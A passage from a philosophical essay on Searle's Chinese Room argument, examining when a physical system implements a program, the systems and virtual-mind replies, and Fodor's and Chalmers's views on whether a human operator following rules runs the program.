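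The objection has more force against the idea that running a program produces experience. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) says that computation depends on what could have happened, while consciousness presumably depends only on what does happen. Kanai and Ma try to avoid this problem by counting only parts that help produce the system's present state, so that idle backup machinery is irrelevant. But the torn pages are all idle throughout the run, and a full counter still needs them. Understanding may be easier to defend here than consciousness. We say that someone understands the word "hamburger" partly because she could have answered other questions about hamburgers, so understanding could plausibly depend on what she would have done.

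### A clerk who only files

Chalmers found that some absurd cases still meet his two conditions. One is an object that contains a clock and a dial. The clock runs reliably through its states, whatever happens around it, and the dial stays wherever someone sets it. We can map this object to a program that needs no inputs, such as the counter when it receives only squiggles. The dial records the starting state, and each combination of dial position and clock reading maps to the state that the program would have reached from that start. Under this mapping, the object satisfies the condition for every starting state, including ones nobody ever selects. Under a different mapping, the same clock and dial run a different program.

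Programs with inputs also need a memory that keeps every input in order, which the room can provide. Suppose the operator acts as a filing clerk and makes no attempt to count. He lays one of the three cards on the desk, then only adds each slip to the top of the stack as it arrives. We map each stack to the state that the counter would have reached. With the circle at the bottom, the stack squiggle, squiggle, squoggle, squiggle maps to 1. If the second slip had been a squoggle, the stack after two slips would have mapped to 0, the correct state, whereas the wall gave the wrong one. The clerk passes all six tests whatever slips he is handed, and the process is causal.

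It would be silly to say that he is counting. Someone has to count the slips in a stack to find out which state it corresponds to, so the counting that the program was supposed to do happens in the mapping instead.

He fails if he also has to announce the count, because he has no way of finding it. But he passes again if we give him a book that lists the right announcement for every possible stack, which makes him a small version of Block's conversation machine. For up to four slips the book needs 93 entries, where the counter needs six transitions. For up to twenty slips it needs more than six million. A larger book could list the reply that the Chinese program C would give at each point in every conversation up to an hour long. Under the right mapping, a clerk who filed the conversation and looked up the reply would satisfy the condition for C, so he would count as running C for that hour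 without carrying out any of its reasoning. This is close to the behaviorism that Putnam said functionalism would imply.

### States built from separate parts

Chalmers's remedy is to describe a program's states as combinations of separate components, and to require a separate physical part for each. In the circuit, for example, after a squiggle the left cell takes the value that the right cell had, and the right cell goes high only if both were low. An engineer can change one cell, leave the other alone and see what happens. In the clerk's stack, no part corresponds to only one of the cells, because every slip may affect both.

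The operator with three cards doesn't satisfy the stricter condition either, since he has one card where the circuit has two cells. He runs the same three-state counter as the circuit, but not the same two-cell program. Searle could fix this by giving him two coins, with tails for low and heads for high, and instructions for turning each one. Matching a more detailed description of the program would require more paper or more coins, but it wouldn't obviously require anything a room can't have.

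Kanai and Ma test for separate parts with a slightly more complex machine. It has two one-digit registers, x and y, and displays x. At each step, x takes y's old value, and y becomes 1 if exactly one of the old x and the input is 1, and 0 otherwise. If both registers contain 0 and every input is 0, the display stays at 0. If someone sets y to 1 partway through, the display starts alternating between 1 and 0. A lookup table can give the right display for every series of inputs, but it has no y to set. A recording of one run has no y either, and it shows the same digits even if the inputs change.

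Their other comparison is a circuit that never reuses a part. It has a separate x and y for each step, up to a fixed number of steps, and gives the same outputs as the original. They count it as a different mechanism because no single part plays the role of y throughout. The mapping still works for an operator who writes each new value on a fresh sheet, because he uses the same instructions every time and we can map y to whichever sheet is on top of a particular tray. The circuit has new gates for every step and nothing equivalent to the tray.

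Even requiring separate parts may not exclude every bad mapping. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* treats a recent result by Sutter and colleagues as a stronger triviality argument than Putnam's or Searle's. With enough freedom in translating between a low-level system and a high-level model, one can answer every "what if things had been different?" question that arises from the model. The translations are complex and look rigged, much like our mapping for the filing clerk. It seems sensible to require f to be simple as well, so that a person can read off a state without running the program. How simple f must be remains somewhat vague, but the requirement is clear enough to separate the cards from the stack.

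The philosopher John Haugeland reaches a similar conclusion by considering symbols. He holds that a digital system needs dependable ways of writing and reading its tokens, the particular marks or voltages that count as instances of a symbol. The operator can put out the square on purpose and recognize it the next morning, but nobody can put a wall into w₂ on purpose or tell by any ordinary means that it is in w₂. The clerk can write and read single slips, but he has no token for the count. Searle's original room does well by this standard because Searle assumes that he can identify every symbol by its shape.

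### The dilemma for Searle

Searle's argument needs a standard for mappings, and either a loose or a strict one creates a problem for him. If any mapping will do, the room runs C, but so does the wall. Searle could then refute strong AI without the operator or the book, just by pointing out that walls run C and don't understand Chinese. Defenders of strong AI would reply that they never meant anything so permissive by "running a program", and they would be right. If the mapping has to satisfy the stricter conditions, Searle has to show that the room and the computer match, which he can't do just by calling his rules "the program".

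For the counter, showing this takes six checks. For C it would take vastly more, since a program with only a hundred two-valued cells has over 10³⁰ states. Engineers test a computer by checking that each part follows its rule and inferring the rest, rather than by checking every state. Searle can ask us to test his book the same way, instruction by instruction, and say that he would have followed a different instruction if a different slip had arrived. This seems reasonable to me, though limited.

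 Whether a person who chooses to follow a rule is the right kind of cause is a further question.

### What depends on the observer

In the 1990s, Searle denied that there is any physical fact about whether such a mapping is genuine. He allowed that adding causal conditions to the definition of computation might exclude the wall, but he thought the deeper problem was that physics deals with things like mass and charge, not symbols. A voltage is a "1" only because someone treats it as one, much as paper is money only because people use it as money. He concluded that computation is relative to an observer, and remarked that he should have seen this ten years earlier.

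This view is less damaging to the room than it might seem. Something can depend on people without being arbitrary, as money does. The people outside the room treat its slips as questions and answers, as users do with a computer's inputs and outputs, so relative to these people, both the room and the computer may run C. Searle can also say that he is only borrowing his opponents' notion of running a program to refute them. This is his best reply to the dilemma because he then doesn't need his own theory of implementation, but he must meet any standard his opponents reasonably set.

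Rey objects that a property can be missing from physics without depending on an observer. Physics has no term for kidneys, for example, but kidneys filtered blood long before anyone described them.

Lerchner's 2026 paper revived the dispute. He distinguishes the physical process by which a transistor settles at a stable voltage from "alphabetization", in which someone assigns that voltage to a symbol from a finite alphabet. A change from 2.0 to 2.1 volts is a physical event, but it doesn't affect the computation, because someone has decided to treat both voltages as the same symbol. He argues that only a "mapmaker", an agent that already has experiences, can make this assignment. He concludes that computation presupposes consciousness and so can't produce it, and he calls the opposing view the abstraction fallacy.

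His main illustration is a device that steps through a series of stable voltages. The series can be mapped to a melody, the same melody backward, or a list of stock prices, and nothing in the voltages favors one mapping over the others.

Bishop and Nasuto agree with Lerchner and add a simpler example from Spencer and colleagues. A logic gate outputs 5 volts if both inputs are 5 volts, and 0 volts otherwise. The gate computes "and" if 5 volts means "true", but "or" if 0 volts means "true". They conclude that what a system computes always depends partly on the mapping. In their view, causal conditions like Chalmers's narrow the range of acceptable descriptions, but someone still has to choose the states, the boundaries, and what counts as an input.

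On the other side, Ma and Kanai (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism*, accept that labels are up to the observer and deny that everything else is. They distinguish three kinds of choice:

- Labels, such as calling a voltage "true" or a musical note. These are arbitrary, because changing them changes no prediction about the system.
- The boundary of the system, the variables that describe it and the interventions to consider. A scientist has to choose these, but the choice can be wrong, since it may predict effects that don't appear when someone intervenes.
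- The level of detail at which to describe the system. Once the other scientific choices are in place, they argue, the system's own responses determine this.

They say that Lerchner's melody example shows only that labels are arbitrary. The example is a single series of states, like our run of the wall, whereas a mechanism also determines what would have happened with other inputs.

The counter supports them on this point. Suppose we try to relabel its states and inputs while keeping the same transition rule. The slip that always leads to the circle has to be the squoggle, because a squiggle leads to a different card from each starting card. The circle therefore has to be 0, the square, which follows it after a squiggle, has to be 1, and the triangle has to be 2. We can still rename the three states "red", "green" and "blue", but their pattern of transitions stays the same. Even the gate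 can be relabeled in only some ways. Exchanging "true" and "false" turns "and" into "or", but no relabeling of its voltages turns it into "exclusive or". "Exclusive or" is true in two of its four cases, when exactly one input is true, while the gate's output differs from the rest in only one case. Bishop and Nasuto themselves note that the number of consistent interpretations falls as a logical system becomes more complex.

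They are right that somebody has to decide to look at the cards rather than the creases. But Searle doesn't need the room to run only C. According to strong AI, whatever runs C understands, so it doesn't help a defender that the room also runs other programs under other descriptions. And if Lerchner is right that every computation needs a mapmaker, the room has one as much as the computer does. His argument would defeat strong AI without the room, but it gives no reason to think that the room and the computer differ.

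Ma and Kanai's position creates more difficulty for Searle. They distinguish implementing a program, which requires a mapping that works across all the relevant inputs, from "intrinsically realizing" it, which also requires the mapped states to be real causal divisions in the system rather than groupings an observer devised. They say the Chinese Room's failure to understand is no surprise if the room only shuffles symbols by rulebook and lacks the relevant causal organization. But if it has the same organization as a system that does understand, Searle has to explain what is missing.

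Searle could reply that imposing this requirement abandons strong AI, as he did when others proposed adding a robot body. But if an ordinary computer running C meets the requirement, the room has to meet it too. Anyone could point to the card on the desk as the counter's state, but for C, Searle would have to say where in the room each component is.

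## Deciding what in the room corresponds to the computer

In the three-card counter, the state is on the desk, not in the operator. If he left mid-count, a colleague could continue correctly using the desk and the instructions. It matters where the room keeps the states of C, the program for conversing in Chinese, because Searle reaches his conclusion by asking one part of the room, the operator, whether he understands.

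### A table of parts

An ordinary computer has a processor, which carries out instructions one after another, and a memory, which holds the instructions and the data they work on. The room has a counterpart for each.

| In the computer | What it does | In the room |
|---|---|---|
| Processor | Carries out the current instruction | The operator |
| Stored program | Fixes what to do in each situation | The instruction book |
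| Stored data | Holds the symbols the program draws on | The "data banks" of Chinese symbols |
| Working memory | Holds intermediate results | The scratch paper |
| Program counter | Keeps the place in the program | The operator's finger on a line of the book |
| Input and output | Connects the machine to its users | The slot for slips of paper |

Searle doesn't mention a finger, but the operator needs some way to keep his place.

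A program in a book does nothing by itself. Computer scientists call a program in execution a process. *Computer Processes and Virtual Persons* (Rapaport, 1990) describes a process as the text of the program plus a "state vector", which records the next instruction and the current value of every variable. In the room, the book contains the text, the scratch paper holds the values, and the operator's finger marks the next instruction. The operator has to keep very little of the state in his head, at most a symbol he has read but not yet copied.

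We can check what corresponds to the computer by removing or replacing parts of the room. Schmied (2004), in *Demolishing Searle's Chinese Room*, suggests taking away the program. Searle would be unaffected, but the correct answers would stop. The philosopher David Cole, whose argument Rapaport discusses, keeps the program and replaces the operator. Someone else could take Searle's place, and the Chinese conversation would continue. The operator is therefore like a processor chip, which the computer needs but an engineer can replace with another. Schmied concludes that Searle is not running the same program as the computer, though according to this table the room is.

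Searle could reply that he alone runs the program and uses the book as a tool. When a woman does long division with pencil and paper, we say that she is dividing, not that she and the paper are. This is a fair point about the verb "run", but it doesn't help his argument. If the operator alone counts as running C, a defender of strong AI will deny that whatever runs C must understand. The defender's claim was about the whole computer, and hardly anyone thinks that a processor chip understands anything by itself. Searle's opponents did invite some confusion about this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the title of a 1978 paper by Schank attributes understanding to the computer, while the text attributes it to the program.

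### Asking the operator

The systems reply is easiest to understand as an objection to how Searle uses this table. He puts his question to the processor and treats the answer as a result about the computer. In *What's Really Going on in Searle's "Chinese Room"*, Rey (1986) rejects Searle's 1980 claim that in the Chinese case "the computer is me", and says that the person in the room is just the computer's central processing unit (the processor).

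In *The Curious Case of the Chinese Gym*, Copeland objects that Searle's argument is invalid because it draws a conclusion about the system from a premise about the man. Copeland compares this with inferring that a company has never sold pajamas to Korea because its cleaner never has. Critics usually add that the room as a whole understands Chinese, but Copeland does not. He agrees with Searle that simply asserting this begs the question, and he thinks a system running Schank's program would not understand.

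Damper objects to a similar example of Copeland's, in which a clerk has no taxable assets in Japan but his organization may have some. Damper says that company law creates organizations so that they can own things, and that nothing comparable is true of the room. He is right about this difference, but Copeland needs only one case with a true premise and a false conclusion to show that the form of inference is invalid. Damper also doubts that Copeland's point differs much from the systems reply, if that reply means only that the system *could* understand. This weaker claim is better for a critic to make, because it is enough to block the inference.

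Searle could make the inference valid by adding a premise that nothing else in the room contributes understanding. He clearly believes this, since he finds it hard to imagine how anyone "not in the grip of an ideology" could think that a person together with bits of paper understands what the person doesn't. Most people would probably agree with him. But one could have the same doubt about a chip together with a memory. So the doubt is a reason to question strong AI from the start, and it doesn't depend on what the operator reports.

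### The memorized room

Searle's main answer is to remove every part except the operator, who memorizes the rules and the data banks, does all the calculations in his head, and works outdoors. He still understands no Chinese. Searle concludes that the system doesn't either, "because there isn't anything in the system that isn't in him".

The table of parts still applies, but everything in its last column is now inside one person. His memory of the rules replaces the book, and the numbers he keeps in mind replace the scratch paper. A mapping must therefore assign states of his brain to states of the program.

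For a small program this seems possible. Suppose the operator only imagines the two coins that stood for the circuit's memory cells. We can check that they still work as separate parts with a test he could easily pass. While both coins show tails, we tell him to turn the right one to heads and leave the left alone. If he is still running the two-cell program, the next squiggle will lead him to heads on the left and tails on the right. Without our interference, it would have led him to tails on the left and heads on the right.

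It is less clear that the operator meets Chalmers's stricter demand for a separate physical part for each component when he works from memory. Two sheets of paper are separate, but the same neurons might help store both imagined coins. Whether they do depends on how brains work, which Searle's thought experiment can't settle. If the brain failed the demand, Searle would have a problem with each version of the thought experiment. In the room with paper, the mapping is clear, but the operator is only a part of what runs the program. Outdoors, the operator contains everything, but we may not be able to say which physical parts of him are the components.

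Even if the mapping succeeds, the operator isn't identical with the system he contains. He existed before he opened the book, and he could forget all of it and still exist. The mapping also leaves out most of what is going on in him, such as his hunger or his plans for the evening. But Searle's argument doesn't require the two to be identical. He says the system is "just a part of him", so he needs a principle for inferring what is true of a person's parts from what is true of the person.

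Copeland supplies the missing premise that if a person can't do something, no part of him can do it either. He then describes a case to show that this premise is false. Researchers kidnap a man and imprint a program on a small area of his cortex, without harming his other abilities. The program proves theorems of tense logic, which deals with statements about the past and future. The man watches the formulas and proofs on a screen but doesn't understand them. Part of him can prove the theorems even though he can't. If Searle answered that the man can prove them because a part of him can, he would have to dismiss the man's sincere denial. He would then have to dismiss the operator's denial that he understands Chinese too.

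Searle might reasonably say that proving theorems is different, since a machine can do it without understanding them. Copeland answers with a second case, in which researchers get the operator's liver to emulate a brain. But Searle wouldn't accept that an emulation understands anything. A harder case for him would be one where surgeons put a Chinese speaker's living brain in the operator's abdomen, with its own microphone and loudspeaker. Searle holds that brains have the causal powers needed for understanding, and he sees nothing odd in saying that his own brain understands English. This second brain would understand Chinese while the operator did not. Searle could say that the brain was inside the operator but not part of him. But then Searle would need to explain why a memorized program, which is also inside the operator, is part of him in the sense Searle's principle requires.

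This doesn't show that the memorized program understands anything, since a second brain has plenty that the program lacks. But Searle can no longer rely on the general principle and has to argue about this system in particular.

### Two people in one head

Searle considers the suggestion that the operator has one subsystem for English and another for Chinese, and replies that the two are "not even remotely alike". He says the English subsystem knows that the stories are about restaurants and that "hamburgers" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese subsystem knows only which squiggle follows which. He adds that the Chinese subsystem is really just a part of the English one, because the operator follows its rules in English.

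Searle's description of the Chinese subsystem is plainly true of the operator, who knows nothing about the symbols except their shapes and the rules for them. The dispute is over whether it is also true of the subsystem. The subsystem's dependence on English doesn't settle this, because the operator's own understanding depends on neurons that don't individually understand English.

Cole and Block therefore argue that memorizing the book would not turn Searle into the system. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they compare the result to a case of multiple personality, with an English speaker and a Chinese speaker in one head. Cole argues that if someone asked in Chinese "How tall are you?" or "What did you have for breakfast?", the answers would not give Searle's height or his breakfast. Searle's beliefs, memories and tastes would not influence them, apart from his willingness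 to do the work. If anyone understood the questions, it would be someone with a different life story from Searle's.

Cole then imagines a program that answers questions in both Chinese and Korean. The Chinese and Korean answers display different memories and opinions, and each speaker denies knowing the other's language. Rapaport sets out the argument formally, with S as the operator, Pc as the person who seems to answer in Chinese, and Pk as the person who seems to answer in Korean.

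1. Pc and Pk are different people.
2. Pc is identical with S if and only if Pk is.
3. If both were identical with S, they would be identical with each other, which step 1 rules out.
4. Therefore neither of them is S.

In the paper version of the room, the operator would use one section of the book and one tray of papers for Chinese, and another section and tray for Korean. Rapaport points out that because no information passes between the two, we can divide the state vector in two, so there are two processes. The operator is the processor they share, and asking him what he understands wouldn't tell us about either process.

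Rapaport accepts that the argument is valid but thinks identity is the wrong relation. The operator *implements* Pc and Pk, and one machine can implement two different things. We might still wonder whether there are two people at all. A novelist could answer letters as two characters who share no memories or opinions, and we wouldn't conclude that there were two extra minds. Cole's case shows only that if running the program creates someone who understands Chinese, that person isn't the operator.

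Supporters of the virtual mind reply agree that the operator doesn't understand Chinese, but they don't claim that the system of operator and paper does either. They say that a running program may create a new mind, distinct from both. Similarly, one game console can run a clever character who speaks Chinese and a stupid one who speaks only English, without the console being both clever and stupid. On this view, the question for strong AI is whether running the program creates any understanding of Chinese, whoever has it.

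Haugeland makes a related criticism of the memorized room. Searle asks what it would be like for him to carry out, consciously and in his own mind, the operations that are supposed to produce "another mind". Haugeland thinks Searle's experience is irrelevant, because Searle is only the implementer. Chalmers similarly calls the operator a "demon" who merely helps the causal process along, and says that the operator's conscious states are no evidence about the system's.

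### Does the operator really fail to understand?

In *Computers, Persons, and the Chinese Room. Part 2*, Ricardo Restrepo (2012) holds that the operator does understand Chinese, which nearly everyone else in this dispute denies. He calls his position the persons reply. In its first half, he sides with Searle, arguing that the operator is the computer and that the operator's mental states are the ones that matter. He says that if the operator didn't understand Chinese, computational theories of the mind would be false.

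Restrepo then proposes treating the man as a participant in a psychology experiment. He reverses the languages, so that a man who knows only Chinese follows rules for English, because English-speaking readers can better judge whether someone understands English. If invited to go sailing "at the bank", this man would not mistake the riverbank for a financial bank and reply that the guards would throw him out. If given a passage about someone called Rocky who is planning an escape, he would take Rocky for a wrestler or a prisoner depending on the title. He would also show semantic priming, recognizing a word such as "bird" faster after seeing a related word such as "robin". Restrepo argues that if understanding explains these results in ordinary speakers, we should explain the man's results the same way.

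Restrepo admits that we know the results in advance, since Searle has stipulated that the man's answers match a native speaker's. A more serious problem is that the man receives these tests as English symbols and answers them by following the book, so they test the whole system. To test the man himself, we need to bypass the book, for example by asking him in Chinese what "bank" means. Restrepo expects him to answer correctly because the book would include instructions for such questions. But Searle's book has no rules for conversing in the operator's own language about the symbols he handles. If it did, it would be partly a bilingual dictionary, and the man could learn English from it in the ordinary way. We could also show him "robin" and time how quickly he then recognizes the Chinese word for bird. Someone who knew both languages would probably recognize it faster than after seeing an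 unrelated word, but we have no reason to expect this of the man.

Schmied and Damper give better reasons for hesitating over the memorized version. Schmied agrees that the man in the room speaks no Chinese. But once the man has memorized the program, he produces the Chinese himself, so Schmied thinks we need a new reason to deny that he understands it. Damper, drawing on a 1980 commentary by Robert Abelson, recalls learning his multiplication tables by rote and feeling that he understood multiplication better as he used them to solve problems. He doesn't find it obvious that the man who has memorized the program understands nothing, though he notes that the man, unlike him, has no teacher to help.

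Rapaport thinks that the operator understands Chinese without knowing that he does. He compares the operator to a student who has never heard of greatest common divisors but follows instructions for computing them. Given 48 and 36, she writes 12, without knowing that it is their greatest common divisor. Similarly, Rapaport says that if the Chinese-speaking process understands, whatever implements it does too.

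This comparison has the same weakness as Levesque's with addition, because computing takes only the right steps, while knowing Chinese includes knowing what the words are about. If Rapaport wants to use "understand" for what the operator can do, Searle can accept that usage and reply that proponents of strong AI promised more. Even an operator who eventually worked out what some symbols meant would not support strong AI. He would have learned this by using his human intelligence to notice patterns, whereas strong AI requires that running the program be enough.

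### Who has to prove what

The psychologist Stevan Harnad (2001), in *Minds, Machines and Searle 2*, defends Searle on the central point. He argues that if mental states are computational, a mental state missing from one implementation of a program is missing from all of them. We normally can't look into another mind, but Searle can become an implementation himself and honestly report that he doesn't understand. Harnad calls this "Searle's Periscope", and he considers the version in which Searle memorizes the program decisive. He thinks it is ad hoc speculation, of a sort that could save even creationism, to suppose that memorizing meaningless symbols would produce a second mind that Searle was unaware of.

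Donald Perlis, a computer scientist, argued with Harnad about this in *Virtual Symposium on Virtual Mind* (Hayes, Harnad and colleagues, 1992). Perlis thinks computationalists should expect a second mind, since they hold that minds arise at a higher level from lower-level processes that may understand nothing. Here, Searle's conscious work takes the place of the neurons. Perlis says that calling the result implausible just expresses disbelief in computationalism, and that the room adds no further reason for it. Harnad answers that he never claimed to have a proof. We can't prove that a stone doesn't understand Chinese either, he says, but we are right to believe that it doesn't. He says that a "virtual mind" is only a set of symbols that we can interpret as a mind, and that we should no more confuse it with a real mind than a simulated fire with a real one.

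Perlis is right that the second mind isn't an excuse invented to escape Searle. Harnad's periscope also shows less than he suggests. If we ask the man in English whether he understands Chinese, he says no. If we ask in Chinese, the answer from the same mouth is yes. Harnad discounts the Chinese answer because it comes from following rules. It is poor evidence, since a lookup table could give it, but the English answer is good evidence only about the English speaker.

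The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose finds it very implausible that carrying out an algorithm could produce a "disembodied 'understanding'" that had no effect on the consciousness of the person doing the work. He gives the example of a crowd the size of India's population sharing the calculations. Cole describes a case that counts against this view, in which each of his own neurons is conscious. The neurons would find it absurd that they were jointly producing someone who understood English, and they would be wrong. Penrose might say that real neurons have powers that clerks passing slips of paper lack. He may be right, but the clerks' ignorance doesn't support that claim about neurons.

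Shaffer argues that Searle's critics are the ones begging the question, because they assume that the right symbol manipulation is enough for knowing Chinese, whether they attribute that knowledge to the operator or to the room. His charge is fair against anyone who infers from the table of parts that the room understands Chinese, because the table shows only what runs the program. It doesn't apply to Copeland, who claims only that the man's ignorance of Chinese doesn't settle whether the room understands it.

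If the match holds, strong AI implies that running C produces understanding both in the room with paper and in the man outdoors, whether that understanding belongs to the whole system or to a virtual mind. Searle can't refute this just by reporting that he doesn't understand Chinese. He needs a reason to think that the system doesn't understand it either, and his best one is that nothing in the book, the papers or his memory of them connects the Chinese word for hamburger with hamburgers. A defender of strong AI would have to explain what connects them, and saying that the understanding belongs to something other than Searle doesn't explain this.

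## Judging whether a person following instructions executes the program

Searle says in the abstract of his 1980 article that he wants to show how "a human agent could instantiate the program" and still not understand. A mapping between the room's states and those of the program for conversing in Chinese can't settle whether the man instantiates the program, because it records which state follows which but not how one state brings about the next. In a processor, a stored voltage switches transistors, which set the next voltage, whereas the man in the room reads a rule, understands it and chooses to obey it. So even if every state of the room corresponds to a state of the program, someone could object that obeying a program's instructions isn't the same as running it.

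### What a person brings to the job

Margaret Boden, a philosopher and cognitive scientist, pointed out in 1988 that the operator is a conscious agent, while a computer's processor is not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports her objection and adds that nothing in a computer literally reads the data or knows what a symbol is. Transistors change state, and people find it useful to describe the changes as operations on symbols. The operator does read, since he recognizes each shape and knows what an instruction such as "replace the circle with the square" means.

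Haugeland thinks the difference is smaller than this. He argues that we can make sense of a computer as executing a program only if we see its processor as responding to the instructions as meaningful. On his view, the operator's grasp of English has a counterpart in the processor. But few of Searle's other critics think a processor understands anything.

Searle's argument doesn't depend on Haugeland's view. Under strong AI, anything can do the processor's work, and a man can carry out his instructions even though he understands them. His intelligence would matter only if it changed the result. For example, if he guessed what a character meant and wrote down a reply he preferred, he would no longer be running the program.

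The operator can also make mistakes. In *The Conscious Mind*, Chalmers requires a system's transitions to be reliable but doesn't say how reliable. Suppose the operator gets one step in 10,000 wrong, at random. He has about a 37 percent chance of completing 10,000 steps without an error, but only about one chance in 22,000 of completing 100,000. He could instead carry out each step three times and keep any result that comes up at least twice. If his errors are independent, he will then get only about three steps in 100 million wrong, and his chance of completing 100,000 steps without an error will be more than 99 percent. Engineers build similar checks into computers because stray radiation occasionally flips a stored bit.

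Repetition won't help if the person misunderstands a rule. If he always takes "left" to mean right, he is reliably running a different program rather than making random errors.

Unlike a processor, the man in the room can refuse an instruction, so he follows the rules only as long as he is willing. But a processor's transitions also depend on something outside the program, such as a power supply, and a laptop still counts as running a program even though someone could unplug it. Willingness seems to be the same sort of background condition, provided that it covers every instruction. If the man would refuse to follow any rule that told him to copy ten thousand symbols, he would fail the counterfactual condition for those rules, even on a day when none of them came up, and would be running at most part of C. His ignorance of Chinese helps here, because he can't object to an answer for being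 rude or false.

Searle's story doesn't cover these matters. Damper complains that Searle leaves this sort of detail to his readers, but Searle can fill it in as he likes, since he needs only one possible operator who is careful and patient.

### Fodor's change of mind

The philosopher Jerry Fodor, one of the main developers of the computational theory of mind, eventually decided that even a perfect operator would not be running the program. He didn't make this claim in his first reply to Searle, in 1980. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he granted then that a system could run the same program as a brain without having the brain's beliefs. He thought that to have those beliefs, the system also needed the right causal connections with the world. A robot might have those connections, but not if they all ran through a man sitting in its head. Fodor accused Searle of inferring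 that no connection would work from the fact that the man was the wrong one.

In "Yin and Yang in the Chinese Room" (1991), Fodor distanced himself from that reply. He now held that instantiation should be defined so that a symbol must be the "proximate cause" of its effect, with nobody in between. A slip in the room doesn't meet this condition, because it leads to another slip only if the man reads the first and writes the second. Fodor concluded that "Searle's setup does not instantiate the machine that the brain instantiates", and that the room was therefore irrelevant to the claim that a system speaks Chinese if it is strongly equivalent to a Chinese speaker's brain, meaning that it has the same inner workings and doesn't just give the same answers.

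In 1980, Fodor did not challenge the matching premise and gave up the claim that running the right program is enough. In 1991, he rejected the premise, so Searle's example no longer forced him to give up that claim.

Searle took Fodor to be claiming that the man does not implement the program's steps precisely because he sets out to implement them. He complained that Fodor offered no argument for this claim, and called the objection "perhaps the most desperate" of the "zillions of criticisms" of the Chinese Room argument.

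Searle's summary isn't quite fair, because Fodor objects to the man's position in the causal chain, not to his intentions. A sleepwalker who moved the slips in the same way would be in the same position. But Searle is right to ask for an argument, and he had recently given one for his own side. In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* he says he can do long division by consciously going through the steps of an algorithm, and that a machine can go through the same steps without being conscious of them. He concludes that both implement the same algorithm. If this is true of long division, Fodor has to explain why it isn't true of C.

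*Subsymbolic Computation and the Chinese Room* (Chalmers 1992) describes the operator as simulating a run of the program, stepping through it by hand. The operator may still be executing it, because whether simulating something amounts to doing it depends on what is simulated. In *The Conscious Mind*, Chalmers observes that nobody gets wet when a computer simulates a hurricane, whereas a simulation of a system with a causal loop has a causal loop itself. Long division seems more like the loop, since anyone who simulates every step of a division has done the division.

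### How direct must the cause be?

A slip of paper in the room is a cause of what the operator writes next, though it acts through him. If someone secretly changed the slip, he would write something different. Fodor's condition still has some appeal, because the symbols might only seem to act on one another while the operator makes every change. When one puppet hits another and the second falls over, the blow didn't knock it down, because the puppeteer moved both. But the puppeteer is following a script and would drop the second puppet even if the first one missed, whereas the operator acts on what he finds on the paper.

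It's less clear what Fodor would forbid between a symbol and its effect. The operator isn't the only one who fails every condition in this table.

| Forbidden between a symbol and its effect | What else fails |
|---|---|
| Any physical intermediary | Every chip and every brain |
| Looking up an instruction | Interpreted programs and processors with microcode |
| A single part that every change passes through | Ordinary computers with one processor |
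| A person who understands the instructions | Turing's human computers |

If we take "proximate" literally, it rules out even computers and brains, because a bit in memory reaches the processor through wires and amplifiers, and neurons mostly affect one another by releasing chemicals into the gaps between them. Fodor needs the brain to instantiate a machine, so he can't object to such intermediaries.

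He might mean that nothing should come in between at the level at which we describe the program. This allows wires and chemicals, but it seems to exclude a lot of ordinary software. In the two-button circuit from earlier, the wiring itself takes the counter from 1 to 2. A programmer could instead store the counter's six transitions as a table and use an interpreter, a program that carries out another program's instructions one at a time. Each button press would then change the counter only because the interpreter found the right row and acted on it, much as the operator does with his book. Many processors work in a similar way, using microcode, a layer of small built-in programs, to break an instruction into simpler operations.

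A defender of strong AI can hardly deny that interpreted programs run. Chalmers notes that programmers had for years built script-based memories like Schank's as an extra layer on top of ordinary programs. They also usually run connectionist models, which are networks of simple neuron-like units, on ordinary computers, and Chalmers says this doesn't make the models any less connectionist. If a program with this extra layer didn't count as running, most of the programs that functionalists have proposed as models of the mind would never have run.

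People carried out programs before electronic computers did. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Turing wrote programs in English for human "computers" during the wartime effort to break German codes, and these workers didn't need to know what the programs did. If Fodor accepted that an interpreter runs a program but denied that a person can, he would have to say that these workers never ran Turing's programs, although a machine that took over their work line by line would have.

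Fodor can define the word that way, but this gives him a narrower version of strong AI, on which C produces understanding in anything that runs it without a person in the chain. Searle's room doesn't refute this version. Searle could automate the room, with motors to turn the pages and move the slips, but then nobody inside could report a failure to understand. A better reply would be to ask why removing the person should help produce understanding. If Fodor answered that direct causes have some power that indirect ones lack, he would be conceding that the steps of the program are not enough by themselves, which is close to Searle's own position.

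James Moor's charge against Searle sounds a little like Fodor's. In *The pseudorealization fallacy and the Chinese room argument*, Moor (1988) calls the argument "dead right and dead wrong", meaning right about a wrong conception of AI and wrong about a right one. Philosophers use "realize" much as they use "implement", so a pseudorealization is presumably something that passes for an implementation of a program without being one, and the fallacy would be to draw conclusions from it about real implementations. If Fodor is right, this fairly describes what Searle does. But Moor doesn't blame the conscious operator in his abstract, and the label would fit other faults too. For example, a room with a phrase book would also be a pseudorealization of a program that reasons. The label doesn't supply the argument Searle asked Fodor for, because a critic who uses it still has to say what the room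 lacks.

### The demon in the skull

Chalmers defends strong AI without excluding the operator. In *The Conscious Mind*, he supposes that the program copies the neurons of a Chinese speaker who is looking at a red apple, and then turns her brain into Searle's room by small steps. First, tiny demons replace her neurons one at a time. Each demon takes in signals from its neighbors, calculates what signals the missing neuron would have sent, and sends them. When demons have replaced all the neurons, neighboring demons begin to merge, so that one demon does the work of two and records the state of each neuron on a slip of paper. In the end, a single demon moves among billions of slips, updating each one according to the slips near it.

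The states depend on one another in the same pattern throughout. At the last stage, one slip affects another only through the demon, but Chalmers says the links between slips are "causal relations nevertheless". He adds that a simple lookup table could do the demon's job, which seems right as far as running the program is concerned. If a device replaced the demon and made the same changes to the slips, the program would go through the same states, so running it doesn't require the demon to be conscious.

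Chalmers also makes a more ambitious claim, that the room would be conscious. He argues that if the final system had no experience of red, the experience would have to fade along the way while the system kept behaving exactly as before. And if someone could switch between a circuit of neurons and a backup run by demons, the speaker's experience would change back and forth without her noticing. He finds both results implausible. Searle could accept them, because he thinks behavior can stay the same while understanding disappears. But Searle has no reason to dispute the point about causation, since he wants the operator to count as running the program.

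A critic might object to the merging because neurons act on their neighbors along separate routes, many of them at once, whereas every change to the slips passes through one demon. But a functionalist who required separate routes would also have to exclude an ordinary computer that simulates a brain, since every update to a simulated neuron passes through its processor. Chalmers says that in such a computer there is real causation between the voltages that stand for neurons. It's hard to see how someone could accept this but deny that there is real causation between the slips.

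### One neuron by radio

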